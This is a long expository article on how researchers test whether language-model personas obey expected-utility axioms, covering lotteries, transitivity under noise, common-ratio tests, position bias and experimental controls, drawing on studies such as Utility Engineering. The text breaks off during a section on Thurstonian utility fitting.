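# Testing language-model personas against expected-utility axioms in lottery choices

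## What does it mean for a persona to obey expected-utility theory?

In research on large language models, a persona is a described person whom a researcher prompts a model to answer as. Personas stand in for survey respondents in social science and for the users an AI agent acts for, and some researchers want to combine the preferences of many personas into one target for AI systems. Expected-utility theory is the standard account in economics and decision theory of consistent choice between options with uncertain results. A persona obeys the theory if its answers to many such choices are consistent with one another.

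Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, built personas from the records of real survey respondents in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They instructed the model to "take on the role of a survey respondent" with a given age, gender, city, level of education and monthly income. The model might play, for example, a 34-year-old woman from Sydney with a bachelor's degree. It then had to answer a series of questions as that woman, such as whether she would take 8 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of paying 20 or 0.5.

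Neither answer is a mistake. The gamble pays 10.25 on average, but a cautious woman may well prefer the 8. Expected-utility theory allows either answer to a single question of this kind but restricts which combinations of answers she may give across questions, so a test must put many questions to the same persona.

Other researchers write the attitude to risk into the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) builds each such persona from a clause about its attitude and a clause about its intentions. One of the intention clauses reads, "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option." A prompt like that tests whether the model can follow an instruction about risk, whereas a persona made of age and income leaves the model to supply the attitude. The demographic prompt is not entirely neutral either, because Song and colleagues also told the model to concentrate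 on "comparing the differences in expected values between the options", and a persona that then answers in an orderly way may do so because of that hint. Results about default models, which answer with no persona, do not automatically carry over to personas.

### Lotteries, preferences and the four axioms

A lottery, in the technical sense, is any option with a stated probability for each possible outcome. A roulette bet is a lottery, and so is an operation with a 99% success rate, if the patient is willing to act on that figure. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with a probability of 1.

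To prefer A to B is to rank A above B. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out both views. The economists' reading is the workable one for personas, because a researcher can record which option the model outputs without settling whether a language model judges anything. "The persona prefers A" is therefore shorthand for "the model tends to output A under the persona's prompt."

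John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what follows when preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions, or axioms. The usual modern list has four. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes test questions for each axiom, and most of the examples here are adapted from them.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the persona prefers one of them or is indifferent. Example: between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it has an answer, even if the answer is "indifferent".
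- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Example: a persona that prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car prefers the train to the car.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Example: there is some chance of $30, with $10 otherwise, that the persona values exactly as much as a sure $20.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Example: a persona that prefers $30 to $20 also prefers a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

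The completeness axiom requires a definite comparison between any two options. A person may have no view on whether it is better to make two more people literate or to let two more people reach the age of sixty. Robert Aumann complained in 1962 that the axiom demands such comparisons even in far-fetched situations that nobody will ever face. A language model told to reply "A" or "B", by contrast, nearly always does, so it formally satisfies the axiom. Tak and colleagues therefore ask each question twice, with the options in reversed order, and count a violation if the model's choice changes with the order. This check is reasonable, but it arguably detects a bias towards one position on the page rather than a missing preference.

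The traditional defence of Transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a small fee to trade C for A, ending up with the original option and less money. A persona has no money to lose, so the more important problem in its case is that no numbers can represent cyclic preferences. B would need a higher number than A, C a higher one than B, and A a higher one than C.

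Some people find Continuity too strong because they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for £10. Stefánsson gives the usual reply in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, and so accept a tiny chance of death for that sum. To test for Continuity, the researcher raises the chance of the better prize from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A persona with continuous preferences switches only once, from the sure amount to the gamble.

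Independence is the axiom that the theory relies on most, and it attracts the most criticism. Suppose one lottery gives A with probability p and C with probability q, and another is the same except that B replaces A. If a lottery's value is the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, C adds the same amount to both lotteries, so the choice between them depends only on A and B. Many people nevertheless violate the axiom, most famously in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In their questions on Continuity and Independence, Tak and colleagues told the model to maximise its monetary gain because they needed a known ranking to build the mixtures from. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can do the arithmetic needed to follow a stated goal, but provides rather little evidence about preferences that a persona brings to the question.

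A further condition, often unstated, is that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however those probabilities come about. For example, a prize for three heads in a row is as good as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball among eight, because both have a one-in-eight chance. Stefánsson lists this condition as a separate axiom, called reduction of compound lotteries, and reports the complaint that it rules out liking or disliking the gambling itself.

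### From choices to a utility scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of the lottery L and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. If u fits the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

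By the theorem, a persona whose answers satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not the model calculates expected utilities. The axioms cover all of the infinitely many lotteries that can be built from the outcomes. A finite list of questions can therefore reveal violations, but even a thorough test that finds none cannot establish that the persona obeys the theory.

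Lotteries are useful for learning how a persona values ordinary outcomes because a ranking of sure outcomes gives only their order. Suppose a ranking assigns 2 and 4 to one pair of outcomes and 0 and 5 to another. A coin toss over the first pair averages 3, and a coin toss over the second averages 2.5. Replacing 5 with 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin toss now has the higher average. Since either number represents the ranking equally well, averages and sums of such numbers are meaningless.

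Lotteries fix the distances. Suppose that a researcher asks a persona about its town library, which may close (the worst outcome), open three days a week (outcome B) or open every day (the best). The ranking leaves it unclear whether B is nearly as good as the best outcome or hardly better than closure. So the researcher offers B for certain against a gamble on the library opening every day, with closure if the gamble fails. When the chance of success is 95% the persona gambles, and when it is 20% the persona takes B. Say that the persona is indifferent at 70%. The zero point and the unit are free, so let the worst outcome have utility 0 and the best utility 1. Then:

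u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

B's utility of 0.7 also determines how the persona must choose between gambles the researcher has not yet offered. Suppose the researcher offers a 50% chance of B or a 40% chance of the best outcome, with closure otherwise in both cases. The expected utilities are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the persona must choose the second gamble. If the researcher lowers the 40% to 30%, the persona must choose the first. The preference switches at exactly 35%, because Independence allows one to replace B with the 70% gamble that the persona values equally, and half of 70% is 35%.

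A fourth outcome allows a stricter test. Let D be a library that opens one day a week, and let the persona be indifferent between D and a 40% chance of the best outcome, so that u(D) = 0.4. The difference in utility between D and B is then 0.3, the same as between B and the best outcome. The persona must therefore be indifferent between three days a week for certain and a coin toss between one day and every day, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. A utility scale is cardinal if such ratios of differences are meaningful. Changing the zero point and unit doesn't affect these ratios. On a scale from 1 to 5, D gets 2.6 and B gets 3.8, and both differences are 1.2. A researcher who varies the chance five percentage points at a time can locate each utility only to within 0.05, and the predictions must allow for that.

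However, each persona has its own utility scale. Two personas may agree on every lottery about the library even if the outcomes range from a catastrophe to a dream come true for one, and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. Their choices would not show this difference, because each scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that these utilities cannot be compared between individuals without further assumptions.

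Research on language models often uses "coherent" to mean something weaker than obeying expected-utility theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked default models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a written set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They call preferences coherent if complete and transitive, properties that guarantee only a ranking. They also estimate distances between outcomes by fitting a statistical model that places two outcomes further apart the more consistently the language model picks one over the other. These distances measure how decisive the answers are, but they may not predict choices between lotteries, so Mazeika and colleagues define the expected-utility property separately.

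### Caution, curvature and weighted probabilities

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the lottery. If the woman from Sydney is indifferent between her gamble on 20 or 0.5 and a sure 7, her certainty equivalent is 7. This is below the gamble's average payoff of 10.25, so she is risk-averse. A risk-neutral chooser's certainty equivalent equals the average, and a risk-seeking chooser's is higher.

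Risk aversion does not violate the axioms. A chooser who obeys the theory must be indifferent between a lottery and a sure outcome with the same expected utility, but utility need not be proportional to money. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the graph of utility against money bends downwards, and a chooser who maximises expected utility will turn down many gambles that would make money on average. If the graph bends upwards, the chooser seeks risk. The graph can also bend downwards over some ranges of money and upwards over others. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a curve in 1948 to explain why the same people gamble in casinos and insure their houses.

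To measure risk aversion with a single number, Song and colleagues assume constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), for which the utility of a payoff x is

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

A positive r means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality and a negative r means risk-seeking. (At r = 1 the formula is undefined, so the logarithm of x is used instead.) For the Sydney gamble, r = 0.5 gives a certainty equivalent of about 6.7, so a chooser with that r prefers a sure 8 to the gamble but prefers the gamble to a sure 6. The Sydney survey includes both choices. A chooser with r near 0.33 would be indifferent between the gamble and the sure 8.

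"Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same factor changes no choice. The Hong Kong survey used the Sydney lotteries with all payoffs a hundred times larger, so a persona with CRRA preferences would answer both surveys identically. A persona that became more cautious at the higher stakes would violate CRRA but might still satisfy all four axioms, so finding that no single r fits does not by itself show that a persona violates the axioms.

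Economists and philosophers have two complaints about explaining caution by curvature alone. The first is that it has absurd consequences when applied to small stakes. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximizer who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, at every level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. Such universal caution is still consistent with the axioms. The second complaint is that the theory cannot distinguish a person who values extra money less from one who dislikes taking chances. In the library example, u(B) = 0.7 might reflect how good three days a week would be, or how nervous the persona is. This difference doesn't affect predictions of choices between lotteries, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the number as the strength of a wish.

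Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, allows a further source of caution. Besides counting losses more heavily than gains, people respond to a stated probability p as if it were a different number, a decision weight w(p). Tak and colleagues use a common formula for it:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

With α = β = 1, the weight equals the probability. With α below 1 and β = 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

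Unlike curvature, this kind of weighting conflicts with Independence. If the library persona has α = 0.65 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration, it gives a 70% chance a weight of about 0.60, so indifference at 70% puts the utility of B at about 0.60 instead of 0.7. A 50% chance has a weight of about 0.45, which gives the 50% chance of B a value of about 0.27. A 30% chance of the best outcome has a value of about 0.32. The persona therefore prefers the 30% chance of the best outcome, whereas expected-utility theory predicts the opposite preference from the same indifference point. Because one indifference point cannot distinguish curvature from weighting, the test needs a second question that scales the probabilities down.

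### Coherence, stability and resemblance

A persona is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms. It is stable if its preferences stay the same when the researcher repeats the question, rewords it or moves to another kind of task. It resembles the person described if that person would choose in the same way. Studies conflate these properties too often, and a persona can have any of them without the others. For example, a persona that always picks the highest average payoff is coherent and may be stable, but few people choose like that.

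Song and colleagues tested how closely personas resembled real respondents. They estimated r from the respondents' choices and from those of matching personas, which they ran on two 2024 OpenAI models. The table gives the average r in each city.

| City | Real respondents | GPT-4o personas | o1-mini personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
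| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The GPT-4o personas were far too cautious. For the Sydney gamble, an r of 0.420 corresponds to a certainty equivalent of about 7.3, and an r of 1.387 to about 1.7. The o1-mini personas came closer to the real respondents in most cities, and in Hong Kong they were less cautious than them. That does not fit the paper's summary that both models are more risk-averse than people. Both models are now old, so the particular numbers probably matter less than the method.

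The same data provide almost no evidence on coherence or stability. Estimating r assumes that the choices follow expected utility with a CRRA curve, and the procedure returns a number even when they do not. Song and colleagues also ran each question three times and kept the majority answer, so a persona that split two to one looks the same in the analysis as one that gave the same answer all three times.

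Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing stability. They gave models personas with 24 different sets of priorities over the persona's own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The personas then answered 15 standard preference instruments and played three games in which those priorities conflict. Preferences estimated from the instruments did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although a model fitted to one game had some predictive value for the others. These were mostly social preferences, and attitudes to risk may be more or less stable. The estimated preferences broadly followed the priorities in the prompts, with exceptions that varied by model and game. This comparison measures resemblance to a description, which is easier to achieve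 than resemblance to a living person because the prompt states the priorities.

Real people violate Independence, and a faithful persona of someone who does will violate it too. A researcher who selects or trains personas for coherence may therefore make them less like the people they describe.

Coherence and stability matter when we average personas' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem, the usual justification for such an average, assumes coherent individuals, and an unstable persona contributes a different utility each time someone measures it. Even if a panel of personas, such as a simulated citizen assembly, is coherent and stable, it represents the citizens only as far as its members' preferences resemble theirs.

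## How can a test tell incoherent preferences from noisy answers?

The axioms describe a chooser with one settled preference between any two lotteries, but a language model often gives different answers when a researcher repeats a question word for word. If a persona picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its preferences may be circular, or it may have a consistent ranking and have made one error. Three answers are too few to tell which. Variation is not irrational in itself, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people also choose differently when they face the same trade-off twice. A test must therefore estimate how often the persona gives each answer, then check whether a coherent but noisy chooser could have produced those frequencies.

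### Estimating choice probabilities

The researcher first writes the persona text and keeps it identical for every question in the set, because changing it partway through in effect replaces one chooser with another. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only a persona's attitude to risk and then asked about unrelated matters, such as which of two differently coloured phone cases the person would use. The colour choices shifted even when the prompt stated that the person had no colour preference. Depending on the model, the choice probabilities moved by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of the test scenarios.

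Each question then offers two options, and the model must choose one. The template that Mazeika and colleagues used for default models is typical. It labels the outcomes "Option A" and "Option B" and tells the model to reply with the letter only. Every question goes into a fresh session. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) presented gambles to default Llama models this way, one trial at a time, so that no choice could influence another. In one long conversation, the model could stay consistent by following its earlier answers, and the test might overstate its coherence.

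The researcher also asks each question with the options in reversed order, because position effects can be very large. In 27 runs examined in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models without personas judged pairs of texts and chose the first text 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the run. For one GPT-3.5 judge, two runs of the same comparison on the same day gave 11% and 49%. Labels can also bias choices. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 43 models that favoured the letter "A" even after the researchers had randomised the order of the options. If "A" always comes first, reversing the options balances both biases but does not separate them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling the options with randomly assigned codes. The wording of the question should also stay fixed, because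 *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that it can strengthen or weaken such biases in default models.

Repeating the question many times gives the choice probability, the share of runs in which the persona gives a particular answer. This share depends on a setting called the sampling temperature. Before it answers, the model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. If the two permitted answers have scores s₁ and s₂ and the temperature is τ, then the probability of the answer with score s₁, setting aside all other words, is

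P = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)]

If s₁ is larger by 1, the model gives that answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of noisy choice, in which every option has a fixed utility plus a random shock and the temperature sets the size of the shocks. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero gets the same answer every time in principle, but can't tell how close the decision was.

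Mazeika and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1 and ten repetitions of each prompt, which gives twenty answers per pair across both orders. This is a rather small sample. If the true probability is 50%, the share observed in twenty answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, against 5 points for a hundred answers. With open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, a researcher can read the scores directly instead of repeating the prompt. However, *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the option with the highest probability as a first word often differs from the one the model names when it writes its answer out.

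The same persona must also answer every question in the set. In their simulated citizen assembly, Mazeika and colleagues assigned six citizen profiles, drawn from US census data, to each question. This suited their purpose of producing average preferences as a training target. But no citizen had to answer a whole set of related questions, so the votes cannot be used to test whether any individual citizen's preferences were transitive.

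### How many cycles can slips produce?

Suppose a town council can pay for a library (A), a bus route (B) or a swimming pool (C), and a persona truly ranks them in that order. The researcher asks the persona about each of the three pairs once. The persona answers each question wrongly with probability e, independently of the others.

Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In one, the persona picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which takes two correct answers and one error. In the other, it picks B over A, C over B and A over C, which takes two errors and one correct answer. Adding the two probabilities gives

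P(cycle) = (1 − e)²·e + e²·(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A persona with perfectly transitive preferences and an error rate of 10% produces a cycle 9% of the time. A persona that answers at random has an error rate of 50% and produces a cycle 25% of the time. A persona with circular preferences and an error rate of 10% produces one 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).

The researcher can estimate the error rate e without knowing the true ranking by asking each question twice. The two answers disagree when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e), twice the rate at which independent errors produce cycles. So a persona that gives different answers to 18% of repeated questions should produce cycles on about 9% of triples, and a rate well above that is evidence of something other than independent errors.

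Real error rates differ from pair to pair, because close calls are harder. The 25% ceiling still holds as long as errors between A and C, the outcomes furthest apart in the ranking, are no more frequent than errors on the other two pairs. Above 25%, a single ranking with independent errors becomes very hard to defend. A low rate is less informative, since a persona at zero temperature may never contradict itself on a repeated question.

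### Majorities and mixtures

With enough repetitions, the researcher can test the choice probabilities directly, without assuming a common error rate. There are two main ways to state what transitivity requires of P(A,B), the probability that the persona picks A over B.

Weak stochastic transitivity treats the more frequent answer as the preference. It requires that if a persona chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. When this holds for all triples, one can assign each option a number such that the option with the higher number in any pair is chosen at least half the time.

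The mixture model of transitive preferences has no single ranking. On each occasion the persona answers from one of several rankings, each transitive, and P(A,B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Any ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C, and this limits the choice probabilities:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober note that, with up to five options, the mixture model adds only the requirement that this inequality hold for every triple.

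A persona can satisfy either condition and violate the other. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 90% and P(A,C) is 60%, the majorities are transitive, but the left side of the inequality is 1.2, so no mixture of rankings can produce these numbers. Three personas who never make a mistake can illustrate the opposite case.

| Persona | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | A, B, C | A | B | A |
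| Farmer | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Student | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Two out of three personas prefer the library to the bus route, two out of three prefer the bus route to the pool, and two out of three prefer the pool to the library. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each persona's own preferences are transitive. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull's writings on church elections five centuries earlier.

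A researcher who pools answers across personas can therefore find cycles that no single persona has. If the researcher draws one of these three personas at random for each question, the answers form a cycle a third of the time (8/27 + 1/27), compared with a quarter of the time for coin tosses. If the same persona answers all three questions, the answers never form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens inside a single default model. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of fifty items, under four wordings and in both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The test used strong stochastic transitivity, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines. It requires that if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time,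 A beats C at least 80% of the time. They measured how far the models' choices fell short of this and compared the shortfall with simulated data from one noisy ranking. In nearly all cases the models' shortfall was larger than one noisy ranking would explain, and it remained significant when they fixed the wording and the order.

In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

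This is good evidence that a default model's answers contain more structure than one ranking plus errors, but several explanations fit it. Chawla and colleagues describe the model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives absorbed from many writers. Yet they found several rankings even on questions with a correct answer. One model placed Denver third among American cities in some of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which they acknowledge looks like confusion about Denver. They also concede that correlated noise could look like multiple rankings.

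A single ranking may also be noisier for some items than for others. A model that is very unsure about A but has firm views on B and C may pick B over C nearly always and A over C only 55% of the time, even though A ranks highest. The statistical model of Mazeika and colleagues gives every outcome its own amount of noise, so violations of the strong condition do not refute it, but violations of the weak condition would. Chawla and colleagues nonetheless list this statistical model among their targets.

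With small samples, a test needs an "undecided" verdict as well as "pass" and "fail". Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, who found that Llama models rarely violated either condition, used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit a transitive model and one that also permits cycles. They counted a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

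### When noise looks like a violation of Independence

The usual test of Independence consists of two choices. The first is between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. The second divides both probabilities by four, so the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Anyone who follows expected utility theory and prefers the sure $30 must also prefer the 25% chance of $30. Many people instead take the sure $30 and then the 20% chance of $45, a pattern economists call the common-ratio effect. In an early experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of participants chose the sure amount, and 65% then chose the riskier of the two scaled-down lotteries.

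It seems natural to count how often this pattern occurs, count how often its mirror image occurs, and put any difference down to a real violation, since random errors ought to fall equally on both sides. They do not. Say that a persona obeys expected utility and truly prefers the $30 in both questions, but errs 5% of the time on the sure-amount question and 30% of the time on the scaled-down one. The probability of each combination of answers is:

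- $30 both times: 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%
- the sure $30, then the chance of $45 (the common-ratio effect): 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5%
- the chance of $45, then the chance of $30 (the mirror image): 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%
- $45 both times: 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%

The common-ratio effect appears eight times as often as its mirror image, in a persona that has no such preference.

Unequal error rates of this kind are expected because dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so noise of the same size reverses the choice more often. Under the temperature formula, if a score gap produces an error rate of 5%, a gap one quarter as large produces an error rate of about 32%. If the persona truly preferred the $45 gambles, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

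The economist Graham Loomes warned of this problem in 2005. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) proposed addressing it by asking people for valuations instead of choices. They state what sure amount is exactly as good as an 80% chance of $45, and what amount, received with a probability of 25%, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of $45. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal. The study found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 human participants, which put decades of evidence for the effect in doubt.

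Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute both the claim that paired choices are biased and the proposed remedy. They point out that the bias depends on where the noise enters. If a random shock of constant size affects the value of each whole lottery, the bias is real. But if the noise is in how much the chooser values the money, scaling the probabilities down shrinks the noise in proportion to the difference in value between the lotteries, so both questions have the same error rate. They regard this second model as the proper noisy version of expected utility, because the chooser's preferences at any given moment then obey the axioms.

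They object to valuations because a curved utility function distorts average amounts. Suppose utility is the square root of money and the noise in utility has a standard deviation of 0.5. Without noise, both valuations in the example are $28.80. With noise, the average sure amount rises only to $29.05, but the average for the scaled-down question rises to $32.80, because choosers have to offset the same noise with a prize they win only a quarter of the time. The difference is again a false common-ratio effect. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids averages, but correlated errors can distort the count.

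Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to compare majorities. Under their rule, a chooser violates expected utility only by picking the sure $30 more than half the time and the 25% chance of $30 less than half the time, or the reverse. The noisy persona above passes because it picks them 95% and 70% of the time. Of 143 earlier experiments on people, 41% show the common-ratio effect under this rule and 7% show the reverse effect, whereas 79% show the common-ratio effect when the two frequencies are compared directly. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the same rule finds each effect in 10%.

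They also show that a test can miss real violations if it excuses too much as noise. They simulated choosers who followed prospect theory and so truly violated Independence. A criterion that allows any error rate up to one half on each question rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority rule rejected it in 9,727.

The majority rule seems better for personas, partly because some objections to it apply mainly to human experiments. Those experiments usually pool one or two answers from each of many people, and a pooled majority can mislead, as the nurse, the farmer and the student showed. A persona can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate sessions, so the researcher can apply the rule to each persona alone. The researcher can also combine the two methods by raising the sure amount in steps until the persona takes it half the time, then doing the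 same with the scaled-down lottery. If the noise is symmetric, a persona that obeys expected utility reaches 50% at the same amount in both cases, however noisy its answers are. A persona's majorities could still mislead if it switches between several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suspect default models do.

Whatever the rule, the tester needs to choose payoffs and probabilities carefully. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations on one simulated prospect-theory chooser, and only 383 produced a reversal. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. A persona that passes with arbitrary payoffs may therefore have faced only questions on which almost any chooser would pass. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues have since mapped people's preferences across many such combinations and found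 regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility fail to explain.

### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

When a model answers "A" both before and after the two options are swapped, it has chosen each option once. Tak and colleagues count this as a failure of Completeness, but Mazeika and colleagues think that default models use "always pick A" (or, for some models, "always pick B") to express indifference. Under that interpretation, the answers don't count against the axioms.

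Their best example comes from GPT-4o. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. The order of the options therefore determined its choice at an intermediate sum, where one would expect indifference. They also fitted utilities to many models' choices in two ways. Averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, predicted held-out choices markedly better than using a single order.

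This evidence shows that position decides the answer mainly when preferences are weak, but it does not establish that the model is expressing indifference. A mechanical bias towards the letter "A" would also override weak preferences but not strong ones, and averaging over both orders would improve the fit by cancelling the bias. The explanations differ because, under the second, the model may still have a real but weak preference when it answers by position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes a Llama model that judged its own product descriptions against human ones and decided 72% of the items by position. It chose its own text in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items that it decided the same way in both orders. A 50–50 split can likewise hide a preference.

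Small improvements would test this more sharply. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, reading that as indifference implies that it is indifferent between the car and either sum, which violates Transitivity because it presumably prefers $3,100 to $3,000. A jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to reveal this.

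A test could instead let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and found that 24 default models used them for between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences. Forced choices therefore conceal a good deal of indecision. But a model may answer "Depends" without being indifferent, either because the question lacks detail or because training has made the model evasive.

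Ren and colleagues' results make it harder to interpret a persona's order-dependent answers as indifference. In 515 of 800 checks, models reported a persona's stated neutrality with at least 90% accuracy, yet the persona's choices shifted when its attitude to another matter changed. When two of the models were told to settle ties by taking the first option, 30% to 90% of the questions were still unstable. Since this explicit rule for expressing indifference did not work reliably, it would be surprising if personas followed an unstated one more faithfully. Researchers can reasonably average over both option orders when estimating utilities, but they should report the share of answers decided by position and not simply relabel those answers as ties.

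### Controls

A persona that answers at random, or always picks the first option, has a choice probability of 50% on every pair once the researcher combines the two presentation orders. Those probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, strong stochastic transitivity, the mixture model and the majority rule for Independence. Without controls, a persona that ignores the lotteries can therefore pass all of these tests.

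To detect noisy answers, the researcher includes dominance checks, which are questions where one lottery is better in every respect, such as a 60% chance of $50 against a 40% chance of $30. A persona that cares about money at all should nearly always choose the better lottery, and Buchanan and Foster report that the default models in their study rejected such inferior options. The error rate on these checks gives a rough lower bound on the error rate for harder questions.

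The researcher should also compare the results with a random-choice baseline, computed for the same questions and scoring rule. If each question is answered once at random, 25% of triples form cycles, and 50% of common-ratio pairs show either the common-ratio effect or its reverse. A violation rate of 20% is therefore close to chance for cycles but well below it for common-ratio pairs. For larger sets of questions, the researcher can simulate one chooser that answers at random and another that always takes the first option.

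The prompt should not state what to maximise, which Tak and colleagues' prompt did, or hint at it, which the Sydney prompt did. It may need to specify that the payoffs are in dollars and that the persona can choose only once, but the persona's attitude to risk has to come from its description.

Incidental details need balancing too. Ren and colleagues simulated investment decisions in which the personas had no colour preference and the brochure colours were explicitly irrelevant. Switching from a cautious to a risk-seeking persona raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one, but by 69.5 points when the colours were swapped.

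The same questions should also go to the default model, with the persona text removed and everything else unchanged. If the default model and several very different personas produce nearly the same choice probabilities, the persona descriptions contribute little, and any coherence in the answers comes from the underlying model.

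## Do language models' preferences become more coherent as models improve?

Nearly all the evidence comes from default models, before a persona prompt modifies their choices. Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest claim, arguing that coherent preferences emerge as models become more capable. Later studies suggest that the answer depends on which questions researchers ask, whether the model reasons before answering, and whether researchers examine choices or other behaviour.

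### One scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, although an appendix lists 33 models for most of the experiments. The 500 outcomes included the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to choose one outcome from each pair they were shown, and they saw each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers tested only some of them, using a procedure that chose the next pairs by favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

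To turn the choices into numbers, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value a language model places on an outcome varies from one answer to the next. The value of outcome o follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the values of different outcomes vary independently. The probability of choosing x over y is then

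P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

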